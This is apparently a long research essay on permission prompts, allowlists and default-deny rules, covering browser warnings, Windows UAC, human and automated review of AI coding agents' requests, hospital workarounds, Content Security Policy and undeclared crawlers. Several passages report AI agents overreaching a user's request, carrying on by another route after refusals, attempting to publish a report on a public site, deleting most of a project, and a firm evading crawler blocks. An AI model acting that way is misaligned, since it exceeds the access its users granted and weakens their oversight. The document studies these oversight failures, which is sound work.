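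But users still have to dismiss all those prompts, and the habit may carry over to more serious ones. Google responded with a quieter prompt that interrupts less. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Chrome showed this prompt if the site was among the 5% with the lowest approval rates, the user had refused three such requests in a row within 28 days, or the user had chosen quiet prompts in the settings. The average refusal rate fell by 30%, while the average approval rate fell by only 5%. Chrome has since used a machine-learning model to decide when to quiet a prompt.

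The quiet prompt is a mild form of default-deny that does fairly little harm, because most of the people it spared an interruption would have said no anyway. It also gives websites more recourse than many email filters give senders. According to the Chromium Blog, a site gets the ordinary prompt back once its approval rate improves, and Google planned to publish approval rates for individual sites. A developer can find out what the problem is and try asking at a better moment, which Carlos Fenollosa could not do for his mail server.

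### Windows Vista asks for permission

Microsoft introduced User Account Control in Windows Vista in 2007. Before a program could make changes that needed an administrator's powers, Windows dimmed the screen and asked the user to allow it. Microsoft reported in 2008 that home users with administrator accounts had approved 89% of these prompts in the original version of Vista and 91% after its first major update. The company was concerned that people were answering out of habit.

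Users probably approved these prompts out of habit, because a prompt often followed something the user had just chosen to do, such as installing a program or changing a setting, and refusing stopped that action. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this. If 95% of the programs asking for these powers were harmless, a user who judged every one perfectly would also approve 95%.

Windows 7, released in 2009, showed fewer permission prompts. By default, it stopped prompting users when they changed Windows' own settings but still prompted them when other programs tried to make changes to the computer. Users could choose more or fewer prompts with a slider. Microsoft removed many pointless prompts by creating a list of programs that Windows trusted to make changes without a prompt, but this gave attackers a reason to act through those programs. Security researchers soon showed that malicious programs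 could do this.

### Which prompts do people heed?

Whether people grant a request seems to depend heavily on what they lose by refusing. People granted 12% of notification requests on desktop computers, but about 83% of requests from phone apps and around 90% of those from User Account Control. A website works without notifications, whereas a program that can't get an administrator's approval often can't be installed. In a quarter of the approvals that Cao and colleagues asked about, people said they thought the app wouldn't work otherwise. The comparison is rough, because people also value these things differently, but it suggests that a prompt gives users more of a choice when they can refuse and carry on.

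The evidence on false alarms is also fairly good, since certificate warnings did much worse than malware warnings in the same browsers. The effect of rarity is harder to separate from that of accuracy, because a warning that is often wrong tends to appear often. The three-week phone experiment is the clearest evidence that repetition does damage by itself.

People often ignore a warning even when it states the consequence plainly. The students in that experiment read that an app could charge purchases to their credit card or delete their photos, yet by the end those who saw unchanging warnings installed 45% of the risky apps. Where the information appears may matter more. Chrome put the type of certificate error in its main text, and people's responses varied by up to 24 points depending on the error. Firefox showed the type in a second window, after people had started to make an exception,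 and it made little difference to their responses.

By these standards, the six prompts for the ferry trip are badly designed. If the payment prompt looks like the five before it, the employee has had five chances to learn to ignore it. Removing the image domain prompt would probably protect the payment better than adding another sentence of warning to the payment prompt.

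## Do people check an AI agent's requests before approving them?

A programmer working with an AI agent can face dozens or hundreds of approval prompts in a day. The best usage data come from Anthropic's Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

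The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for whole tasks, but only 3% of individual requests.

Users refused 7% of individual requests in the first article and 3% in the second, and neither article explains the drop. Users may have become more careless, but the models also improved, and a better agent makes fewer requests that deserve a refusal. The group of users answering prompts may also have changed, since anyone who gets tired of them can switch them off and is then no longer counted.

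These figures describe manual approval, which is ceasing to be the default. In auto mode, an automated reviewer decides on most actions for the user. According to *Choose a permission mode*, part of Anthropic's documentation for the product, recent versions start in auto mode, and people who want to approve actions themselves have to switch to a different mode.

### What a 97% approval rate can hide

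As with the prompts in Windows Vista, people who approve nearly everything may still be checking carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous and another 20 are harmless but unwanted, such as an edit to the wrong file. Two programmers each approve 97% of the requests. One checks carefully and refuses exactly those 30. The other refuses 30 at random, and so stops an average of 0.3 of the ten dangerous requests.

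Nobody knows how many of Claude Code's requests are dangerous, but related data suggest the share is small. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Many irreversible actions are harmless, and some reversible ones do damage before anyone reverses them. But if Claude Code's requests are similar, a programmer who refused only irreversible actions would approve more than 99% of requests.

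Experienced users may also supervise differently. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that these users have stopped approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when necessary.

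That is probably true of some of them. But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting is a good way to keep a project on course, but nobody can do it fast enough to stop a command that deletes a database in under a second.

The rejected plans are better evidence that people pay attention. A plan arrives once per task, in ordinary language, before any work starts. Rejecting it can get the user a better plan, whereas refusing a single command usually just delays a task they wanted done. But people often reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show how well they would spot a dangerous one.

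People can also read a proposal closely and still choose the option the agent favors. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. They made four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

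Most of the analysts didn't seem to notice the agent's influence. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports that more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Following the agent wasn't a mistake here, because both options were reasonable and it argued honestly, but it would have been if an attacker had used prompt injection to choose what the agent recommended.

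### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic tested directly whether people check requests by slipping one they should refuse into a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

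The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in this table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
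|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated reviewer stopped alone.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Habituation is the obvious explanation, and the three-week phone experiment found a similar drop. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

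The early figure is more worrying because about five in six testers who got the dangerous command early approved it, before the session's prompts had much chance to tire them. Some may have learned to approve prompts automatically while using other software. Others may have assumed that a coding agent in a test wouldn't do anything terrible, or may not have understood the command.

In the earlier model of when to admit strangers, a reviewer like this is worth little. In the moderate case, where a harmful request causes a loss of 50 and one request in 100 is harmful, a reviewer who catches 13.6% saves an average of 0.068 per request, only slightly more than the 0.05 lost to the review itself. A reviewer who catches 5% saves 0.025, half of what the review loses. In the severe case, where a harmful request causes a loss of 500, asking the average tester is worth −3.38 per request, and refusing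 everything would be far better.

### Would people do better with their own code?

People would probably check an agent's requests more carefully in real work than in a test. The testers had no database to lose, and refusing a command might only have delayed the end of their session. Browser research gives another reason to expect this, because people in laboratories ignored certificate warnings much more often than Firefox users did in real life.

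Other parts of the design made the testers' job easier. They knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real attacker would try to disguise it. Since only the text of the prompt changed, a tester who was following the work could also have noticed that the command didn't belong.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic doesn't say how often the testers refused harmless commands. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of ordinary requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, the 5% they refused late in a session was hardly more than they would have refused without reading anything.

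Anthropic published the results in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default, and a poor score for people strengthened its case for the change. Anthropic had a vendor record the answers, which makes them slightly more trustworthy. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that automated review is better than constantly asking people, though it would still have missed 11% of the commands. Willison, a software developer who had predicted a disaster caused by insecure coding agents in 2026, was more doubtful of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection and wanted more independent confirmation of them.

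Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions where users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Flagged sessions aren't typical, and people who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work, so the comparison between the modes is weak. But the sessions do show that people sometimes let seriously harmful actions through when the code is their own.

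The 13.6% is therefore probably too low for programmers protecting their own systems. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, or about 41%, that would be only half of the 81% needed to make asking better than refusing in the severe case.

Some people do check requests, though they are easy to miss in averages. In one test, 143 testers refused the command. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. An employer that relies on prompts usually can't tell which of its staff do so.

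### Seven things nobody asked for

Most people who use agents to book travel or answer email aren't programmers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 American adults who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day, as it tidied an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished some travel plans. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request.

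Participants worked under one of three permission designs:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people had automated review. A model had decided in advance which actions could run and which needed the user's approval. It let eight run and sent ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach.
- 35 people wrote their own rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

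In the second design, Yan's model couldn't block anything, unlike automated review in Claude Code. It only spared people some harmless prompts, and they still decided every case of overreach.

People who had written their own rules blocked the least overreach, 39.6%, compared with 53.9% for those with automated review and 59.6% for those who approved every action. After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for making several comparisons.

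All three groups let most of the necessary actions go ahead, so the people who blocked more overreach weren't just refusing everything. The table shows how often people approved each case of overreach when the assistant asked them.

| Overreach | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
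| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Approving one of these actions isn't always a mistake. Many travelers would welcome a call to the airport, and $12 for insurance may be a good deal. Yan measured whether the assistant kept to its task, not whether the user ended up worse off. Letting an assistant read private messages that nobody asked it to open is harder to defend.

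Automated review spared one group eight harmless prompts, but this didn't make people stricter about the other ten. They approved slightly more overreach than the group that saw all 18, though the difference could be due to chance. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire people, in which case removing some wouldn't help much.

### Why "ask" gave so little protection

The 35 people who wrote rules made 140 choices. They chose "ask" 114 times, "never" 16 times and "allow" 10 times. Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four kinds of action. Most of these rules therefore postponed the decision until the assistant made a request.

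Thirty-five people with seven cases each made 245 chances for overreach. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 to users, who approved 133. Those approvals made up 90% of the 148 that went ahead.

The rules themselves did little damage, and they did worse mostly because the people who had written them were much more willing to approve requests. If these people had approved requests at the first group's 40% rate, about 80 would have gone through instead of 133. Adding the 15 that ran automatically makes 95 out of 245, or 39%, almost exactly the share the first group let through.

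It isn't clear why. Some of the difference in approval rates comes from who was asked. People who chose "never" for private information weren't prompted about private messages, so those who were prompted were probably more relaxed about privacy. But this can't explain why 60% of all overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the first, because that total includes the overreach the "never" rules blocked.

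Choosing "ask" may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, so they took a prompt as a sign that their rule was working. This is a guess, and Yan warns that the experiment can't identify the cause. Some evidence does suggest, though, that people were stricter in advance than when prompted. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. In 56 cases, someone said "never" to an action, later chose "ask" for that kind of action, and then got a prompt about it. They approved 24 of the 56.

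"Never" would have been the best rule for private information, because the assistant had no legitimate reason to read any that day. Only ten of the 35 people chose it. But people didn't know what the assistant would ask for, and they had good reason to avoid "never" for spending, sending and deleting. They wrote only six "never" rules for those actions, which blocked 11 actions that the user's own requests required. Most people would quickly learn to choose "ask" if their rules wrongly blocked actions that often.

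Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, and their ratings didn't differ reliably. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but didn't clearly save time. Including the time spent writing the rules, people spent 129 seconds on decisions instead of 142, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving would presumably grow over weeks of use, since people write the rules only once.

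The experiment was small and lasted about 11 minutes, and no real money or messages were at risk. Yan also recruited more people for the rules group after random assignment had ended. Without them, the rules did even worse, blocking 25 points less overreach than approving each action did, but only 16 people remained in that group.

### Why did Yan's participants catch more than Anthropic's?

People who approved each action in Yan's study let through about 40% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands. If anything, the gap is larger than that, because nearly everybody in Yan's study approved the call to the airport, and without it their figure falls to 32%.

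A third experiment helps explain the difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each decide on 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the recipient is approved and the file name is innocuous. With a conventional prompt, which briefly described the action, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

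| | Anthropic | Yan | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 paid professional testers | 34 people outside the software industry | 20 volunteers |
| Prompts per person | More than 50 for some | 18 | 12 |
| Requests to refuse | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain description of the action | A short description of the action |
| Bad requests approved | 86% | 40% | 55% |

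The number of prompts surely matters, and so does the share that are bad. In Yan's study, more than a third of the requests were overreach. Someone who has just refused to let the assistant read their bank transactions has good reason to look closely at its next request. But a tester who has approved 50 ordinary commands in a row has learned that there is little reason to look closely, and real programmers usually have too.

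But the number of prompts can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The volunteers in the third experiment made only 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, and still approved more than half of the unsafe ones.

Language probably explains some of the rest. Anyone can understand "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", but a command can be hard to read even for a programmer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 31 reports, the user approved an action from a prompt that gave little idea of its effect. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever code is in setup.py, which the prompt doesn't show. Anthropic called its test commands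 clearly dangerous, so they may have been easier to read than many real ones.

The stakes also differed, though neither study put anything real at risk. Yan's participants imagined an assistant reading their own messages and spending their money. They were strictest about a public post announcing that they were traveling, which might tell a burglar that their home was empty. Anthropic's testers were protecting a test environment that meant nothing to them. Nobody knows yet how much of the gap comes from language and how much from the stakes. To find out, researchers could repeat Anthropic's experiment on programmers' real projects and show half of the programmers a plain description of each command.

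Hossain and colleagues did test what happens when a prompt tells people more. They compared four versions, with 20 people using each:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
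| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice scenario, the last version quoted the user's instruction to send totals only, then stated that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoice data. It left people to work out for themselves that the request was a violation. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further effect of rearranging it was uncertain, and the data were consistent with anything from a large benefit to a small harm.

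The best version of the prompt more than halved unsafe approvals, but people took twice as long to read it as the short version. At 33.2 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take about 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for the short version. Few programmers would put up with either, so an employer could use the best version only by showing far fewer prompts.

### What programmers say they do

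For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115 more. They put the questions about permissions to the 107 respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

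One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but found the requests so similar that they "stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a fast tool. A third still read and answered every request, and found it exhausting. Deadlines made people less likely to check, and one person admitted to reading nothing when work was due in three hours.

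The 47.7% figure is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's testers did. If the same share of testers had read every prompt carefully, and nobody else had caught anything, the careful readers would still have missed more than 70% of the dangerous commands. Careful reading may not be much protection, or many people may read less carefully than they think. The testers may also have been less careful than the practitioners, who answered an unpaid survey about agents and were probably unusually interested in the subject.

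People may overrate their own attention. In response to a separate question in the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions in general, many more than said they read requests carefully. People also seem more confident in surveys than in interviews. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents were doing, while almost half of the people interviewed described their understanding as partial or nonexistent.

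Many practitioners sensibly save their attention for the requests that matter. In the survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. More than half (56.1%) said they would never give an agent full administrative control of a machine, and 61.7% said they would never let one see sensitive data. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to approve requests that only read information.

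A programmer who really worked this way could approve 97% of requests and still be well protected. But dangerous and harmless commands appear in the same kind of box, so the programmer has to read each one to find out which need attention. About a quarter of respondents (25.2%) said they focus on the command or the title, and 31.8% said they check which file a request names. Programmers using these shortcuts would notice a request to delete an important folder, but would miss the innocent-looking setup.py.

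Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One practitioner refused several of an agent's requests while fixing a bug. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that users often want the agent to find another way, for example when it can finish the job without the password it asked for. But when a prompt offers only "allow" and "deny", the user can't say whether they object to one command or to the whole approach.

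## How do people and companies get around rules that block too much?

People who are tired of permission prompts can approve a whole class of requests in advance or switch the prompts off. Researchers who studied similar behavior in offices and hospitals found that people mostly did it to get their work done.

### A limited supply of patience

The research behind *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) began in the 1990s because a technology company was worried about what it spent on resetting forgotten passwords. The researchers collected 139 questionnaires, about half from the company's employees, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction company. Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank.

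Employees blamed the rules. One said he had to write his password down because the company made him change it every month, a rule meant to limit the damage from a stolen password. Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle in which a security department sees such workarounds, concludes that users are careless and brings in stricter rules, which take more effort to follow and so lead to more workarounds. They also found that people who had to get around one rule lost respect for the others, so a pointless rule can make people less likely to follow sensible ones.

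People in both companies objected to password rules that didn't fit the work, including rules that were too lax. The technology company insisted on individual passwords for group work, where employees wanted shared ones. The construction company had a policy of shared passwords even for things like personal email, which its employees emphatically rejected because they wanted more protection.

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the burden of a rule against what they thought it achieved. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply less once that burden passes a threshold, and that an organization should treat willingness to comply as a limited budget and use it where compliance matters most.

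Permission prompts draw on the same budget of patience. Suppose a programmer is willing to spend ten minutes a day on prompts and needs 15 seconds to check one properly, which is enough time for 40. If the agent sends 100, 60 requests go unchecked, and the employer doesn't get to choose which 60. Herley asked whether a piece of security advice was worth the effort it took. A rule that passes this test can still do harm by using up patience needed for a better rule.

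Seventeen interviews can't show how big the budget is or whether it refills overnight, but a larger set of interviews provides similar evidence. *Comply or die is dead* analyzes the reasons 126 employees gave for breaking their organizations' security policies, and identifies a conflict they saw between security and productive work.

### When the scanner can't read the barcode

Hospitals have better data, because some of their systems record every exception along with a reason. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) studied such systems at five American hospitals. Before giving a medicine, the nurse scans the barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband, and the computer warns of any mismatch with the patient's orders. The nurse can override the check but has to explain why.

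The researchers watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analyzed a month of records from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes. Nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of the medicines they recorded and 4.2% of the patients. The table gives some of the recorded reasons, in categories that overlap slightly.

| Logged reason | Medicine overrides | Patient overrides |
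|---|---|---|
| Barcode would not scan, cause not given | 24,620 | 318 |
| No readable barcode | 5,062 | 3,631 |
| Dead battery or other equipment failure | 575 | 1,334 |
| Check did not fit the situation, such as a patient in isolation | 259 | 703 |
| Scanning slower or harder than another method | 35 | 12 |
| All overrides with a usable reason | 31,772 | 6,035 |

More than nine in ten of the medicine overrides happened because a barcode wouldn't scan or wasn't readable. Hardly any nurses said scanning was too slow. So nurses mostly overrode the check because it had wrongly blocked a medicine a patient was waiting for, not because they refused to follow a demanding rule.

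However, the nurses chose the override reasons themselves, and "it wouldn't scan" is safer to tell an employer than "I was in a hurry". The records also leave out workarounds that don't need an override. For example, some nurses recorded a medicine as given before the patient had swallowed it, which looks like perfect compliance in the records.

*Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, a later study by Koppel, Smith and colleagues, drew on interviews with hundreds of medical workers and observations of them. The researchers describe workarounds to computer security as the norm in hospitals and report that staff often teach them to one another as correct practice. They give no rates, so this is their judgment rather than a measurement. Following the rules can also take a lot of time. One doctor, whose dictation system logged users out after five minutes, estimated spending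 almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging back in.

At one large city hospital, doctors had to sign death certificates with a digital thumbprint, but the scanner could recognize only one doctor's thumbs. That doctor therefore signed all the certificates, whoever the patient's doctor had been. The hospital presumably wanted the thumbprint to prove who had certified each death. Because the scanner rejected every other doctor, the certificates carried the wrong doctor's name, and they probably looked more trustworthy than ones with an ordinary signature.

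### Programmers who approve commands in advance

Claude Code's users can write allow rules, which let matching commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program.

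Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, 97% of the people who wrote a rule wrote an extremely broad one. If they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about 24% of all active users wrote an extremely broad one, which is still a lot of people.

A programmer who allows only the command that runs a project's tests is using an allowlist as its designers intended, not working around it. But a rule that allows every Python program works like default permit, even though it looks like an allowlist entry in the settings file. Anthropic seems to agree, since its auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules.

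Other users skipped the rules. Before auto mode became the default, about 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Requests that skip review can cancel out the benefit of reviewing the others. In the severe example from the earlier model, a reviewer who catches 90% of attackers makes each request worth +0.44 on average, while a request that skips review is worth −4.01. If more than about one request in ten skips review, the gain disappears, and if one in four does, the average falls to −0.67. Refusing everything would be worth zero if everybody obeyed, but −1.00 if people got a quarter of the requests through anyway. An employer comparing a strict rule with a milder one therefore has to estimate how many people will obey each.

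The calculation assumes that unchecked requests are as risky as the rest, which may be too pessimistic. A sensible programmer might switch off the checks only when the agent is working on a disposable copy of a project. Anthropic's figures don't show how often that happened.

People sometimes get around a rule by turning off a protection they need. A user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its file-deletion protection so the agent could delete some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. This is one of the 290 public reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which date from February 2024 to March 2026. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them (28%). In 41, the sandbox that limited the agent's access to files was a poor fit. Sandboxes blocked legitimate work such as building a project or running its tests, and the software then offered to run the command again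 without the sandbox. The researchers conclude that repeated offers like this push people to turn the sandbox off for good.

They also list rigid policies as a cause in 130 reports, but that count includes permissive policies that let an agent overwrite files it should have left alone, so it doesn't show how often rules were too strict. The reports also can't show how dangerous it is to switch off approval prompts, because people post about agents that destroy their work, not about sessions without prompts where nothing went wrong. If a quarter of all sessions with these tools ran unchecked, as they did in Claude Code, automatic approval would appear in about a quarter of the bad outcomes by chance, which is close to the 28% found. The comparison is crude because the reports cover 13 products over two years, but it is a good reason not to treat the 80 cases as proof.

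According to Anthropic, engineers at the payroll company Gusto were so tired of prompts that they were drifting toward skipping permission checks entirely. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that the platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, found it tedious to maintain lists of approved commands by hand and watch the software reject harmless combinations of them. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated answering prompts, but the company considered skipping the checks too dangerous. One engineer started building a tool that approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so they are probably not typical, but the Nuro engineer's tool is a good example of a workaround that kept most of the protection.

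Agents may also look for another route after a refusal. Anthropic says they usually choose a safer one, but when a report failed to upload to an internal drive at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

An employer can remove the option to switch off the checks, as GitHub's settings allow. But an employee whose work agent can't reach the small travel service from the earlier example may ask a personal agent on a phone to book the ferry. The employer's firewall, allowlist and records don't cover that agent, which may then have the company's card number. Similarly, doctors in the hospitals kept "shadow notes" and nurses kept a private page of tasks because the official system had no good place for them.

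Employees' use of unapproved AI tools is harder to count than allow rules, because the employer's settings don't record it and the employees who do it have a reason not to say so. Surveys will probably have the same problem as the 1999 questionnaire, in which half the respondents skipped the awkward question.

### How a website's allowlist stops protecting it

Companies also weaken their own rules, and websites provide an unusually good record of this. Suppose the travel service lets customers post reviews on its booking page. If an attacker hides a script (a small program that runs in the browser) in a review, each visitor's browser will run it as though the travel service had written it, and the script can read what the visitor types. Content Security Policy, a browser feature, guards against this with a default-deny rule. The website sends the browser an allowlist of places that scripts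 may come from, and the browser refuses to run scripts from anywhere else.

In 2016 a team at Google examined how well this worked, using a search index of about 106 billion web addresses. About 1.7 million sites had a policy, but a million of those used one of five e-commerce packages and shared a handful of policies. After removing duplicates, the team found that 94.7% of the 26,011 distinct policies gave no protection against injected scripts.

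Most of these policies failed because of a blanket exception. Of the 22,425 enforced policies that restricted scripts, 87.6% also allowed any script written directly into the page, which is where an injected script would be. Many sites' own pages were full of scripts written this way, so a site had to rewrite those pages before removing the exception, or the pages would stop working.

Of the 2,437 strictest policies, which had no exceptions this broad, about half failed too. In 41.7% of them, the allowlist included at least one domain hosting files that an attacker could misuse. Most of the 15 such domains that appeared most often on allowlists belonged to Google or the Russian search company Yandex, and each of 12 of them was enough to defeat a policy on its own. AWS's sample list for agents had the same weakness, since it approved everything hosted at amazonaws.com.

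Longer lists were much less safe than short ones, and the typical policy listed 12 domains. If each entry independently has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the chance that a list contains at least one unsafe entry is 27% with three entries and 72% with 12. Adding an entry to a list can only let more servers in, unlike stacking lists, as GitHub does, which can only shut servers out.

Google introduced a strict allowlist for part of Google Maps in February 2015 and had to make five major changes to it that year as the application and the services it relied on changed. The list grew to 15 long entries, at least one of which was unsafe. Google then stopped listing the places scripts could load from and instead marked each approved script with a random code that an attacker can't predict. The team reported that it hadn't needed to change the policy since.

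Saltzer and Schroeder liked default-deny partly because people notice mistaken refusals quickly. That also helps explain why allowlists get longer. Somebody adds a missing entry when the page breaks, but an entry that is too broad doesn't break anything, so nobody has a reason to remove it.

An entry can also become unsafe without anyone changing the list. Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to follow the policies of 10,000 popular domains over time, and found that site owners struggled for years to restrict what their pages could load. Even allowlists that looked secure sometimes contained expired or mistyped domains. A stranger who registers such a domain gains the access that the site gave it. An employer's allowlist for agents would have the same problem if the travel service closed and somebody else bought its domain.

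According to *Security*, a chapter of HTTP Archive's yearly survey of the web, the share of sites with a content security policy rose from 18.5% in 2024 to 21.9% in 2025. Among policies that restrict scripts, 92% still contained a blanket exception for scripts written into the page. Browsers ignore this exception in some cases, for example when the policy also uses random codes in a certain way. About 20% of the policies used such codes. Even if browsers ignored the exception in all of them, it would still apply in roughly 72% of policies that restrict scripts.

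Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* gives a lower figure for June 2026. It found a policy on 170,057 of 819,002 popular sites, and 46.8% of those policies contained the exception. The two figures are compatible because Report URI counted all policies, including the many that don't restrict scripts at all.

The share of policies that use random codes has risen from less than 1% in Google's 2016 sample to between a fifth and a quarter in the two recent surveys. The samples differ, but not enough to explain a change that large. Sites seem to have found it easier to adopt this better kind of rule than to keep an allowlist tight.

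Report URI argues that keeping the blanket exception is "the rational choice" for a site owner who doesn't know every script on every page, because a wrong guess breaks the site. Report URI sells a service that finds those scripts, so it benefits from this explanation. But the Google Maps team had to keep changing its list for much the same reason.

### Agents that don't give their names

A company whose AI agent is blocked can stop identifying the agent, a workaround that employees don't have. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of doing this. sysdesign-wiki's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) summarizes Cloudflare's account. According to Cloudflare, when websites blocked Perplexity's crawlers by name in both robots.txt and firewall rules, Perplexity fetched the pages with another crawler that posed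 as an ordinary browser. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million of these undeclared requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, and 20 to 25 million requests in which Perplexity identified itself. If those counts are right, about 11% to 23% of all the requests were undeclared.

In replies quoted by thevergetoday, Perplexity argued that an agent acting on a user's request isn't a crawler, because it fetches only what that user needs. It also said that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents and that Perplexity uses only occasionally. Perplexity attributed all of the 3 to 6 million daily requests Cloudflare had counted to BrowserBase, and said they were unrelated to Perplexity.

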